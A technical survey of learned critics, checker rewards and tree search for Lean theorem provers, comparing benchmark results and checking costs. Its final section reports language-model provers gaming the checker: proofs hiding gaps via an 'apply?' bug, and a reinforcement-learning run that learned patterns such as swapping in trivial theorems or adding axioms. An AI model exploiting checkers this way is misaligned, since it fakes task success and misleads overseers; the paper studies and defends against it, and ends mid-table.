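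Another option is to use step scores only at the start of training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on agents that edit video rather than do mathematics. With a fixed weight, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while success on the task fell. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

### FormalRewardBench: judging Lean proofs

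*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tests whether language models can distinguish correct Lean proofs from incorrect ones. The benchmark has 250 pairs based on miniF2F problems, 50 for each of five error types. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the errors for four of the types. For the fifth, it added misleading comments to proofs that other models had got wrong. Except for the Python answers, Lean confirmed that each incorrect proof had valid syntax but failed the full check.

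In the main test, the model saw both proofs and had to choose the correct one in both orders. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table shows the results for a leading general model, a model trained to judge answers and a model trained to write Lean proofs:

| Error type | Claude Opus 4.5 | Selene-1-70B (judge) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (prover) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small change, such as swapping two assumptions | 46% | 44% | 16% |
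| Comments that justify a wrong proof | 52% | 44% | 24% |
| Python code instead of a Lean proof | 72% | 96% | 48% |
| Typical prover mistakes, such as applying the wrong lemma | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| A long, elaborate but wrong proof | 60% | 20% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 59.8%, but its result may not be typical of other models because it also helped create the incorrect proofs. Selene was almost perfect at spotting Python, which requires no understanding of the proof, but did worse than random guessing on long proofs and typical prover mistakes.

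A model can evidently write good proofs but judge them poorly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, one of Bourbaki's policies, scored only 9.4% overall. It chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly picked the first. When it scored each proof separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in 13.7% of pairs. Ties count as failures in that test, so this doesn't mean it usually preferred the wrong proof.

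Ulusan and colleagues got these results by prompting general models, judges and provers to assess complete proofs. They did not test critics trained to score individual Lean steps. Lean alone can also settle every pair in the benchmark, whereas a search needs a critic to choose between unfinished proofs that Lean has accepted so far.

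## Does a learned critic still help when a checker is present?

A bad critic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the proof assistant checks every finished proof. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with a prompted critic that can mark a theorem as false. The critic did so 21 times in two runs on the miniF2F test set, and the search later proved one of those theorems. A critic's errors can waste the search budget or steer the search away from a proof, but they do less harm with a proof checker than in natural-language mathematics, where a critic may also choose the final answer.

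How far the final proof can be trusted depends on the final check, so dropping the critic does not make the proof more trustworthy. The final check can also have gaps. An audit in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* found accepted proofs that relied on sorryAx. Dropping the critic does make the system simpler, because developers need no labelled partial proofs and no second model to retrain whenever the policy changes. It also makes errors more predictable, because developers can work out a checker reward's mistakes in advance. For example, a reward that counts conjectures can rank ten special cases above one decisive lemma.

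The case for a critic is that it may help the search prove more theorems, or the same number with less computation.

### What the critics predict

*NanoProof* traces these systems back to Holophrasm, a 2016 prover for the formal language Metamath, in which a neural network proposed steps and predicted how useful they would be. GPT-f (2020) used a language model to write both tactics and value estimates with the same vocabulary. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) trained its critic together with the policy and searched independent goals separately. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, ran a similar search with a policy and critic on a much larger scale.

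The NanoProof system (October 2026) is a small, open prover modelled on AlphaProof. Its critic predicts the remaining depth of the proof, which is the number of tactics left on the longest branch. A case split into four goals that each need three tactics has a depth of four, counting the split itself, and so does a split into two such goals. The goal count in rlCoP would penalise the larger split.

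One network serves as both policy and critic. Its input is the Lean state, followed by a marker that specifies whether to output a tactic or a value. It was trained first on about 258,000 steps of human-written proofs, each labelled with its distance from the end, and then on proofs that its own search had found. Before training on the search's proofs, the program removes redundant tactics, which would inflate the distances that the critic learns. In one typical run, it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

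In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) trained two critics for their Lean prover. The process reward model is trained on labels of +1 for each node from which the search reached a complete proof and −1 for every other node. The distance critic predicts the number of remaining steps, up to 64, by repeatedly halving the range. On a scale from 1 to 8, for example, it would reach 6 by choosing 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. If only the last choice is wrong, the estimate is off by one step.

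A distance critic can fail to recognize dead ends. The NanoProof system stores only successful proofs from its searches, so its critic learns only from states that led to a proof. In the small theorem from earlier sections, "apply Or.inr" leaves the goal p ∧ r, which has no proof and therefore no correct distance. The goal looks easy, so such a critic could well give it a good score. HunyuanProver's process reward model is also trained on failed branches, although a label of −1 may only mean that the search ran out of time.

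### Critics against the policy's own probabilities

A search without a critic can rank partial proofs by how likely the policy was to write them. This ranking needs no additional model, but it doesn't measure how close a proof is to completion.

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2025) describes a critic that learned preferences between states from earlier proof attempts. It raised the prover's success rate on miniF2F from 59.4% to 65.9%, or about 16 more problems. Li, Du and colleagues compared their distance critic with the policy's average log-probability per token, using the same search method:

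| Version of HunyuanProver | Policy's probabilities | Distance critic |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 62.7% (153 problems) | 65.6% (160 problems) |
| 16 | 64.8% (158 problems) | 68.4% (167 problems) |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of nine problems. If the two methods disagreed only on those nine, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 256 times. The results for the process reward model are harder to interpret because Li, Du and colleagues tested it only with Monte Carlo tree search and tested the policy's probabilities only with best-first search.

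BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter prover from 2025, reached a higher score without a critic. It uses best-first search and ranks each partial proof by the log-probabilities of its tactics, adjusted for length. Without the adjustment, longer proofs would tend to rank lower because probabilities multiply. Three tactics with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.125, so they would rank below a single tactic with a probability of 0.4. Averaging the log-probabilities ranks the three tactics higher.

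Lean's verdicts still influence this ranking through the policy's training. The developers paired tactics from successful proofs with tactics that Lean had rejected in the same state, and trained the policy to prefer the successful ones. The model's Hugging Face page, *BFS Prover V1 7B*, lists a miniF2F score of 70.8% ± 0.9 with about 2.5 million tactics per problem. InternLM2.5-StepProver scored 65.9% with about 4.9 million.

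The higher score shows that a good policy can do without a critic at this level, but not that critics are useless, because the systems had different base models and training data. The next version, BFS-Prover-V2, gained more from planning. *NanoProof* lists 86.1% for its 32-billion-parameter model and 95.1% when a general language model also plans the proof. The *BFS-Prover-V2* page on Hugging Face gives the latter result as 95.08%.

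### Switching the critic off

*NanoProof* does not ablate its critic and leaves open whether simple best-first search would do as well. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system in November with and without its critic. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model also predicts how many tactics remain. The system was run on miniF2F with 32 searches per problem and up to 8,192 rounds per search, then tested again with every prediction of the remaining tactics set to 0.

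The search solved 195 of the 244 problems with the critic and 193 without it. The 195 included all 193 solved without the critic. On those 193 problems, the critic shortened the average proof from 17.4 tactics to 16.5.

The critic had little room to help in this test. The full system solved 188 problems with 512 rounds per search and only seven more with 16 times as many. A critic should matter most when a search has few rounds, but Wang and colleagues report no result without it at 512 rounds. The critic had also guided the searches that produced the policy's training data, so the policy may have kept some of the benefit when the critic was off.

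The search without the critic still had some guidance, because it subtracted one unit for every accepted tactic when it passed values back up the tree. This favoured short sequences of tactics. It is in effect a weak checker reward, with the opposite sign to Bourbaki's reward for depth.

A critic that predicts the number of tactics also shares the weaknesses of that number as a measure of work. During reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2 on the problems that all the compared versions solved, partly because the policy packed more into each tactic. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean's median time to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a proof look easier without reducing the work.

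Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, compared a learned critic with random choice for selecting nodes in a search tree. Each node except the root is a complete proof that Lean rejected, together with its error messages. The policy tries to repair the proof at the selected node, or starts afresh if the program selects the root. One version gives every node an equal chance of selection, while the other uses the critic to favor promising nodes. The critic learned to rank later attempts in a successful series of repairs above earlier ones, and starting afresh above attempts that never led to a successful proof.

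The table shows the number of problems solved with each of two policies, Goedel (32 billion parameters) and Kimina (8 billion), both retrained to repair proofs. Each problem gets up to 64 attempts unless stated otherwise.

| Benchmark | Goedel, random | Goedel, critic | Kimina, random | Kimina, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244 problems) | 206 | 212 | 198 | 200 |
| ProofNet (371) | 88 | 90 | 58 | 57 |
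| MathOlympiadBench (360) | 109 | 124 | 31 | 31 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 63 | 63 | 17 | 20 |
| PutnamBench, 256 attempts | 104 | 110 | 21 | 25 |

The critic usually helped, but only the gain of 15 problems on MathOlympiadBench was large. Most of the improvement over the original models did not come from the critic. The original Goedel model solved 32 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts, and repairs in random order nearly doubled that. But running the critic took less than 0.1% of the total time, so even small gains could justify using one that has already been trained.

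### A critic that saves money

The critic in VERITAS is a general language model without special training. The policy first writes five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the program keeps the verified beginning of each and searches from there. The critic estimates the chance of completing the proof from each new state, and the program drops states below 5%. The critic also estimates the chance that the whole search will succeed, and theorems below 10% get two rounds instead of ten.

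| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5: solved | Search cost | GPT-6 Luna: solved | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the critic | 212 of 244 | $0.77 | 202 of 244 | $1.36 |
| Without the critic | 213 of 244 | $1.08 | 207 of 244 | $1.72 |

The critic cut the cost of the tree search for the whole benchmark by 29% with Claude Haiku 5.5 (31 cents per run) and by 21% with GPT-6 Luna (36 cents), but it did not increase the number of proofs. With GPT-6 Luna, it may even have reduced the number by a few, since three runs of the full system solved 202, 203 and 204 theorems. Acharya and colleagues don't say how the search chose between states without the critic's scores, so it is unclear whether that version counts as a search with a checker reward.

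The critic was good at recognising hopeless theorems. The figures below combine both models:

| Critic's estimate of success | Theorems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 52 | 3 (6%) |
| 10% to 30% | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| 30% to 60% | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| 60% or more | 31 | 25 (81%) |

The smaller budget explains little of the low success rate in the first row. Three other search methods used their full budgets on these theorems, and none solved more than two with either model. In the middle rows, the critic's estimates were too low, whereas those of the process reward models in the previous section were mostly too high. Above 30%, the critic's estimates no longer separated easier theorems from harder ones.

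### Adding the two rewards together

The search in *Reward-Oracle MCTS* (August 2026) uses both a prompted critic and a checker reward. Its nodes are plans in ordinary language rather than Lean proof states. One language model plays three roles:

1. The program selects a plan with the standard formula and an exploration constant of √2.
2. As decomposer, the model proposes four possible next steps, each a single sentence, such as a case split or a lemma to establish.
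3. As critic, it rates each step from 0 to 100 for how much it helps the proof, fits the plan, gives concrete guidance and avoids repetition. The program averages five ratings and divides by 100.
4. As generator, it writes several complete Lean proofs for each of the four extended plans. The program calculates the share that compile without "sorry".
5. The program adds the critic's score to this share and passes the sum back to the root.

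The main experiments use four rounds. With two proofs for each new plan, that makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 proofs per problem. The table gives miniF2F results at this budget, with standard deviations over five runs, for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B:

| Method | DeepSeek | Goedel |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 75.2% ± 0.5 | 82.4% ± 0.6 |
| 16 plans at once, no tree search | 74.5% ± 0.3 | 81.7% ± 0.4 |
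| Breadth-first search ranked by the critic | 75.4% ± 0.6 | 82.7% ± 0.4 |
| Tree search, critic's score only | 73.7% ± 0.7 | 81.6% ± 0.6 |
| Tree search, both rewards | 77.1% ± 0.3 | 84.2% ± 0.5 |

With only the critic's score, the tree search did slightly worse than whole-proof sampling. Adding the compile share raised the result by 3.4 points for DeepSeek and 2.6 for Goedel. But the paper doesn't report a search with the compile share alone, so we can't tell from this experiment what the critic adds to a checker reward.

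Even the reported comparison is hard to explain. The generator writes complete proofs of the theorem, so the compile share should stay at 0 until the problem is solved. Until then, the critic's score is the whole reward in both versions, so they should find a first proof equally often. The gap is several times the standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the versions differed in some other way, or some attempts earned the compile reward on problems that are listed as unsolved in the final count.

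Another experiment in the paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from building plans step by step. It kept the budget at 32 proofs but used 16 rounds with one new plan per round. The tree is then a single chain, so the program never chooses between plans and the reward has no effect. This version solved 84.3% with Goedel, the same as the full search. Generating all 16 plans in one round solved 82.1%.

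The choice of critic does seem to matter. In the four-round search, the first round always starts from the root, so the rewards can influence only three selections per problem. Yet replacing the critic changed the result by several points:

| Decomposer | Kimina as critic | Goedel as critic | DeepSeek as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | 82.7% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 83.8% | 80.9% |

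Goedel was the generator throughout. The best combination beat the single chain by 1.8 points, or about four problems, while the combination with Kimina as critic did worse than the chain. DeepSeek was the best critic of Goedel's plans, but it judged its own plans less well than Goedel did. The same DeepSeek model had done badly on FormalRewardBench, so a model's ability to judge finished Lean proofs may be a poor predictor of how well it judges plans.

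### The missing comparison

rlCoP, from 2018, is still the closest thing to a direct test. It solved more problems with a learned critic than with the goal count. Its policy was far weaker than a modern language model, so the critic may have helped more than it would with a modern policy.

A matched experiment would use one fixed policy, one tree search and one set of prompts, and change only the value of a new node:

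| Version | Value of a new node |
|---|---|
| No guidance | The same constant everywhere |
| Policy | Length-adjusted probability of the tactics so far |
| Checker reward | Solved conjectures, new proof states or another count |
| Critic | Prediction of a trained model |
| Both | Weighted sum of the checker reward and the prediction |

Researchers would have to tune the exploration constant separately for each version, because the values have different scales. The budget should cover all tokens and computing time, including the critic's. The test should include both small and large budgets. Every final proof would go through the same check for hidden axioms.

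A second experiment would train a new policy with each version of the search, starting from the same model. A critic might add little to a finished prover but still help produce better training data.

The test would also need more problems than miniF2F has. Suppose one version solves two-thirds of the problems on which the versions disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 disagreements. If the versions disagree on one problem in 20, researchers would need about 1,400 problems. The four benchmarks that Li, Tian and Wang used contain 1,635 in total.

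## What does checking cost, and is tree search still worth it?

In late 2026, the highest scores on the hard benchmarks come mostly from agents that keep no explicit tree. In these agents, a general language model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and continues until Lean accepts the proof. Tree search still does better in some comparisons that hold the model fixed, mainly with small models or small budgets. The results of those comparisons depend on how researchers measure the work, and the number of attempts is a poor measure.

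### The cost of one step

A step of tree search needs a GPU for the language model and a CPU for Lean. For DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, Xin and colleagues ran 256 searches at a time on each node, with one copy of the model per GPU and batches of 512 proofs. Lean ran on a cluster with thousands of CPU cores, with each proof in its own process.

Each tree was also searched by 32 threads in parallel. If they all used the same scores, they would all pick the same node. The program therefore records a temporary reward of 0 for each round in progress and replaces it with the true reward when Lean finishes. With ordinary averages, a node with three visits and a mean of 0.5 drops to 0.375 during a fourth visit, which steers the other threads toward other nodes.

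Much of Lean's time can go into loading Mathlib, its main mathematical library. According to *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), keeping Mathlib loaded between checks saves about 10 seconds per check. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared three ways of running Lean on 5,000 competition proofs, using one machine with eight cores:

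| Setup | Median time per check | 90% of checks finish within | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process for each proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
| AXLE, a cloud service that isolates each request | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| Kimina Lean Server, a pool of running Lean processes | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |

At 2.13 checks per second on eight cores, checking a whole proof takes about 3.8 seconds of one core's time. Sending more proofs at once than there are cores doesn't help. When the number of simultaneous requests to AXLE rose from 8 to 16, throughput stayed at 2.09 checks per second and the median time rose to 4.68 seconds. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a similar limit on a machine with 72 CPUs. Increasing the number of Lean workers from 32 to 64 raised throughput by 15%, but increasing it to 96 added less than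 1%, because the slowest checks determined how long each batch took.

A search program can also save time by checking candidates together. Acharya and colleagues put all the candidates from one expansion into a single Lean file, so Lean loads Mathlib once for the whole group. Stricter checkers take much longer. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues tested two tools that recheck the declarations behind a proof, and measured median times of 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for Comparator. A search can use these tools on complete proofs, but they are too slow to run at every step.

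The program also has to return to the partial proof it wants to extend. It can store the text and have Lean run it again, as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 does. This adds little computation when each model output contains many tactics. If a search built a 30-tactic proof one tactic at a time and reran the earlier tactics each time, Lean would run 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 tactics instead of 30.

The alternative is to keep Lean's proof states available, as Pantograph does. *NanoProof* describes an interface that can also restart from any intermediate state and spreads the Lean processes over separate CPU machines. Keeping the states requires long-running processes. AXLE deliberately keeps nothing between requests, which prevents a faulty proof from affecting the next one but also means that AXLE does not support tree search.

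### A time limit changes the reward

No program can wait forever for Lean, so the actual reward for a finished proof is

reward = 1 if Lean accepts the proof within T seconds, and 0 otherwise

A correct proof that takes too long to check scores the same as a wrong one. Xin and colleagues set the time limit T to 300 seconds. The pipeline in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* allows 60 seconds and retries once after a timeout.

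Timeouts are rare on easy material. In the AXLE test, only 5 of the 5,000 proofs reached the 150-second limit, though those five took about 4% of the total checking time. A higher limit would let some slow proofs finish, but proofs that still timed out would occupy a core for longer.

The reward can also depend on how busy the machine is. If two proofs share a core, one that normally takes 40 seconds may take 80, and a 60-second limit would then change its reward from 1 to 0. With a 150-second limit, AXLE gave the same numbers of passes, failures and timeouts at every load. Training on the reward with a tight limit teaches the policy to avoid slow tactics, including ones that would have worked.

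For partial proofs, a timeout also leaves it unclear whether a step was legal. The VerMCTS guarantee described earlier depends on rejected fragments being impossible to complete, so it no longer holds if the program counts a timeout as a rejection.

### Three budgets of different sizes

Bourbaki's main experiment used up to 512 tree rounds per problem, and whole-proof sampling might use 512 proofs. A best-first search with a budget of 4 × 32 × 600 (four searches, 32 tactics per expansion, 600 expansions each) generates 76,800 tactics.

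Converting these budgets into tokens and Lean time requires a few assumptions. A whole proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B averages about 443 tokens without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the outputs in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* average about 9,900 tokens. Suppose also that a tactic has 25 tokens and takes Lean 0.05 seconds to check, and that a whole proof takes 3.8 seconds, as above.

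| Budget | Model outputs | Tokens written | Lean time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 whole proofs without reasoning | 512 | 227,000 | 32 minutes |
| 512 whole proofs with reasoning | 512 | 5.1 million | 32 minutes |
| 512 tree rounds with 1 to 10 single-tactic outputs each | 512 to 5,120 | 13,000 to 128,000 | under 5 minutes |
| 4 × 32 × 600 tactics | 76,800 | 1.9 million | 64 minutes |

The first three budgets all include the number 512, but their token counts differ by a factor of up to 400. Whole proofs use the most GPU compute because of the reasoning, while tactic search uses the most Lean time.

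The word "attempt" has become even less informative with agents. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that one attempt by the prover Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work, yet both count as pass@1. In their own system, h1, single attempts ran for up to 95 hours and 1,123 rounds. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for the first problem alone.

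Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by cost in dollars, including failed attempts. This accounts for differences in token prices, since text a model writes can cost 100 times as much as text it rereads from a cache. But their figures cover only the language model, so a method that uses Lean heavily looks cheaper than it is.

### A third fewer tokens for the same number of proofs

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* is one of the few papers that give token counts for both tree search and sampling with the same model. Both methods generated 32 complete proof attempts per problem, and neither stopped after a success.

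| Model | Whole-proof sampling | Tree search | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 317,537 tokens | 215,020 tokens | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 321,879 tokens | 215,118 tokens | 33.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-7B | 321,103 tokens | 214,907 tokens | 33.1% |

The search saved tokens because its proofs were shorter, at about 6,400 tokens each instead of 9,900, probably because the model was given a plan and had less to work out. Writing and rating the plans took only about 3% of the search's tokens. The search also solved more problems, so its advantage in this experiment does not come from generating more text.

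Tree search may still take longer than sampling, because sampling can produce all 32 proofs at once, whereas each round of a search has to wait for the previous one. With Goedel, spreading 32 proofs over four rounds took 1.5 times as long as writing them all in one round, and 16 rounds took 2.8 times as long.

### The standings in late 2026

miniF2F no longer separates the best systems. Moalla and colleagues left it out of their tests because modern models have essentially saturated it. PutnamBench is close to the same point. In December 2025, Logical Intelligence reported 637 of 672 problems for Aleph Prover. The leaderboard data that *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites for 30 September 2026 list five systems with all 672, although the entries differ in how they treat problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof.

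The table gives results for several kinds of prover. The Meituan LongCat Team introduced its model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), and *NanoProof* lists the scores of Seed-Prover and BFS-Prover-V2.

| System | Method | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | tree search with a small model and a critic | 50.8% (16 searches, 512 rounds each) | not tested |
| BFS-Prover-V2 | best-first tree search with a planner | 95.1% | not given |
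| LongCat-Flash-Prover | whole proofs and lemmas, with Lean's feedback | 97.1% (72 attempts) | 41.5% (up to 220 attempts) |
| Seed-Prover | long reasoning, with Lean's feedback | 99.6% | not given |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | agent that reads Lean's errors | not tested | 670 of 672 (one attempt) |

With extra attempts on the last two problems, h1 also reached 672. Moalla and colleagues estimate the cost at $17.86 per problem. Logical Intelligence reports roughly $74 per problem for Aleph Prover, which took about six hours on each.

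The gap between NanoProof and LongCat-Flash-Prover is weak evidence about tree search because the two systems differ so much in scale. LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. NanoProof uses a small model trained from scratch, and pretraining the base model behind a system like BFS-Prover takes about a thousand times as much compute as NanoProof's whole pipeline. NanoProof leaves open whether tree search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute.

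### What the agents keep and what they drop

In h1, a language model edits a Lean file. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and the open goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks it against the original statement. If the check fails, another model call summarises the progress and the failed ideas, and work continues from the current file.

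The checker's final verdict is still the reward, since only an accepted proof ends the work successfully. This stopping rule seems to help. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, the coding agent Claude Code solved 63 with Claude Opus 4.8. With Moalla and colleagues' prompt and Lean tools, it solved 73, but it could still give up or stop without a successful check. h1, which has the stricter stopping rule, solved 83 with the same model. It also adds summaries, which may explain part of the increase from 73 to 83.

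LongCat-Flash-Prover also uses the checker's verdict in training, rewarding proofs that pass Lean and some additional checks against cheating. While generating training examples, the team had the model repair the attempt with the fewest errors if every whole proof for a problem failed. The error count is a simple checker reward for unfinished proofs, but the program uses it once instead of passing it up a search tree.

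Most of these agents drop the numerical score for each partial proof and the formula that selects the next one. Instead, the model reads the error message and chooses whether to repair a step or start again. The message gives it more information than a count of accepted steps would, since it can include the missing fact.

The choice between going deeper and starting afresh remains, however. Moalla and colleagues examined it on five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three shorter attempts cost $202 to do at least as well, although repetition reached higher success rates with larger budgets. The best balance varied with the problem and the budget, and setting the exploration constant C in tree search presents the same difficulty.

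### Where a tree still gains

Tree search did better at least some of the time in three recent comparisons. All three searches used a language model to judge unfinished work, so the results are better evidence for tree search in general than for tree search with checker rewards.

With small provers and a fixed number of proofs, tree search can solve substantially more problems than sampling. Using Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and 32 proofs per problem, the search in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems, while sampling solved 18. With 128 proofs, the search solved 36 and sampling solved 22. On miniF2F, the search reached 87.1% with 256 proofs, compared with 84.7% for sampling. Prover Agent, a method that reads Lean's errors, reached 86.2% with 260 proofs, only about two problems fewer than the search.

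Acharya and colleagues compared VERITAS with their own versions of three methods that keep working after the first failures. All the methods started from the same five whole proofs per theorem. The table includes the two stronger alternatives, and the costs cover only the later work on the whole miniF2F test set:

| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5: solved | Cost | GPT-6 Luna: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
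| Five whole proofs only | 175 of 244 | none | 149 of 244 | none |
| New whole proofs after reflecting on errors | 205 | $2.48 | 186 | $2.85 |
| One tactic at a time, with backtracking | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |

VERITAS was both the cheapest of these methods and the most successful, although with Claude Haiku 5.5 it proved only three more theorems than backtracking, which is within the noise. Of the proofs that VERITAS added, 16 of 37 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23 of 53 with GPT-6 Luna started from a partial proof in the tree. The rest started from the original theorem, so the tree accounts for only part of the gain. Automatic repair, which replaces a failed step with standard tactics, completed 12 of the added proofs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 25 with GPT-6 Luna, and a method without a tree could use it too.

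The verified-software experiments by Yao show how the advantage can change with the budget. On the 62 hardest tasks, the tree of working histories started well with GPT-5.4, but the single agent overtook it:

| Model calls per task | Tree | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 solved | 20 solved |
| 30 | 32 | 42 |
| 50 | 45 | 54 |

Tree search stayed ahead of the single agent up to about 120,000 tokens per task. Yao suggests that a single agent tends to persist with its first strategy, while tree search can try a different one sooner. Once the agent has found a workable strategy, it benefits from working without interruption, whereas tree search keeps stopping to decide which branch to continue.

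## Can a prover cheat the proof checker?

Programs that test provers in Lean have accepted false and incomplete proofs written by language models, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof too. Most of the known faults lie outside the kernel, in the software that runs Lean or reads its output.

If a model's training rewards every proof that passes the check, the model learns to write proofs that pass, including ones that rely on a fault in the checker, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code and recommends its strictest check for both.

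### Where a false proof can get through

Several pieces of software handle a proof before it counts as a success, and each can fail in its own way:

| Layer | How a false proof can pass | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Script that reads Lean's output | It misses a sign that the proof is incomplete, or accepts a proof of a different theorem | Compare the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement |
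| Elaborator | A tactic reports success but leaves a gap, or the file changes what the statement means | Use a patched version of Lean, and check the finished proof term separately |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something that nobody has proved | List the axioms and allow only the standard ones |
| Compiled code | A compiled program gives a different result from its logical definition | Reject proofs that rely on compiled code |
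| Kernel | The kernel skips a necessary check | Check the proof with several independent kernels |

A later layer often catches a fault in an earlier one, as when the kernel rejects a faulty proof term. The dangerous faults keep the kernel from checking the right theorem or hide a gap from the script.

### The "apply?" fault

Lean should warn that a proof is incomplete when the tactic "apply?" leaves a hidden "sorry" in it, but a bug in versions before 4.20.0 could suppress the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that the tactic could then report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. The paper found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, one on miniF2F and two by the 7B model on PutnamBench.

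The script that read Lean's output may have been partly at fault. In a May 2025 thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), the Lean user Yury Kudryashov argued that DeepSeek had apparently not run the final proofs through Lean's normal compilation, which would have exposed the problem.

Bourbaki ran on Lean 4.20.1, which already had the fix, so this bug can't have inflated its score on PutnamBench.

### An audit of accepted proofs

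*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* shows how much the bug can distort a comparison. The experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. During the search, a proof counted as successful if it compiled and a scan found no "sorry". Afterwards, the researchers added the command "#print axioms" to every accepted proof, recompiled it, and removed it if it depended on sorryAx, the axiom that stands for a gap. If a removed proof contained a construction known to accompany the bug, they also deleted that construction and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled.

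The table gives the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems, from a single run:

| Method | Proof attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

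At the larger budget, tree search solved 15 more problems than sampling, though its lead appeared to be 26 when false proofs were counted. One of the false proofs, for a problem from the 1997 competition, looks like an ordinary proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, but the inductive step uses "apply?" and was never proved.

The researchers caution against blaming the search for these counts. They think it did not introduce a new way of cheating, though it could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already produced them. The percentages are consistent with this, since the two methods lost almost the same share with 128 attempts, and with 32 attempts the counts are too small to distinguish 31% from 41%. The audit found no sorryAx-dependent proofs from the Goedel or Kimina models, or from DeepSeek on the other three benchmarks.

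Even so, larger searches probably select more false proofs, because a fault can offer a better chance than honest work on a hard theorem. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 gives a genuine proof and one in 500 exploits a fault:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one genuine proof | Chance of at least one false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 128 | 1.3% | 23% |
| 512 | 5% | 64% |

On easy theorems, the prover usually finds a genuine proof early, so the fault rarely changes the count. The extra problems that a larger budget seems to solve are mostly hard. Going from 32 to 128 attempts added five problems to the sampling total, but only one remained after the audit. For tree search, nine of the 17 added problems remained.

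A false proof can also misdirect the rest of the search. Compiled proofs raised a plan's score and the program kept searching after a success, so later rounds were more likely to extend a plan that had led to a false proof. This left less of the search for plans that might have led to a real one.

Updating Lean removes the bug, but a lower score after an update isn't evidence of cheating. *Reward-Oracle MCTS* cites measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the same Goedel-Prover-V2-32B model scored 90% on miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. Listing the axioms a proof uses can distinguish proofs with a hidden gap from legitimate proofs that an update has broken.

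### Nine ways to cheat during training

During the reinforcement learning of LongCat-Flash-Prover, the share of training attempts that passed suddenly surged around step 80. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (March 2026) traces the surge to a loophole in the reward. The checking program confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem was present, but the model could write almost anything else in the file. The team found nine patterns of cheating, which fall into three groups:

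| Effect | Patterns |
|---|---|
| The theorem changes its meaning | Replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name; redefining a background concept; giving a standard relation a new meaning; changing a definition that came with the problem |
| The proof starts from an unproved assumption | Adding an axiom; adding a contradictory assumption that applies to the whole file |
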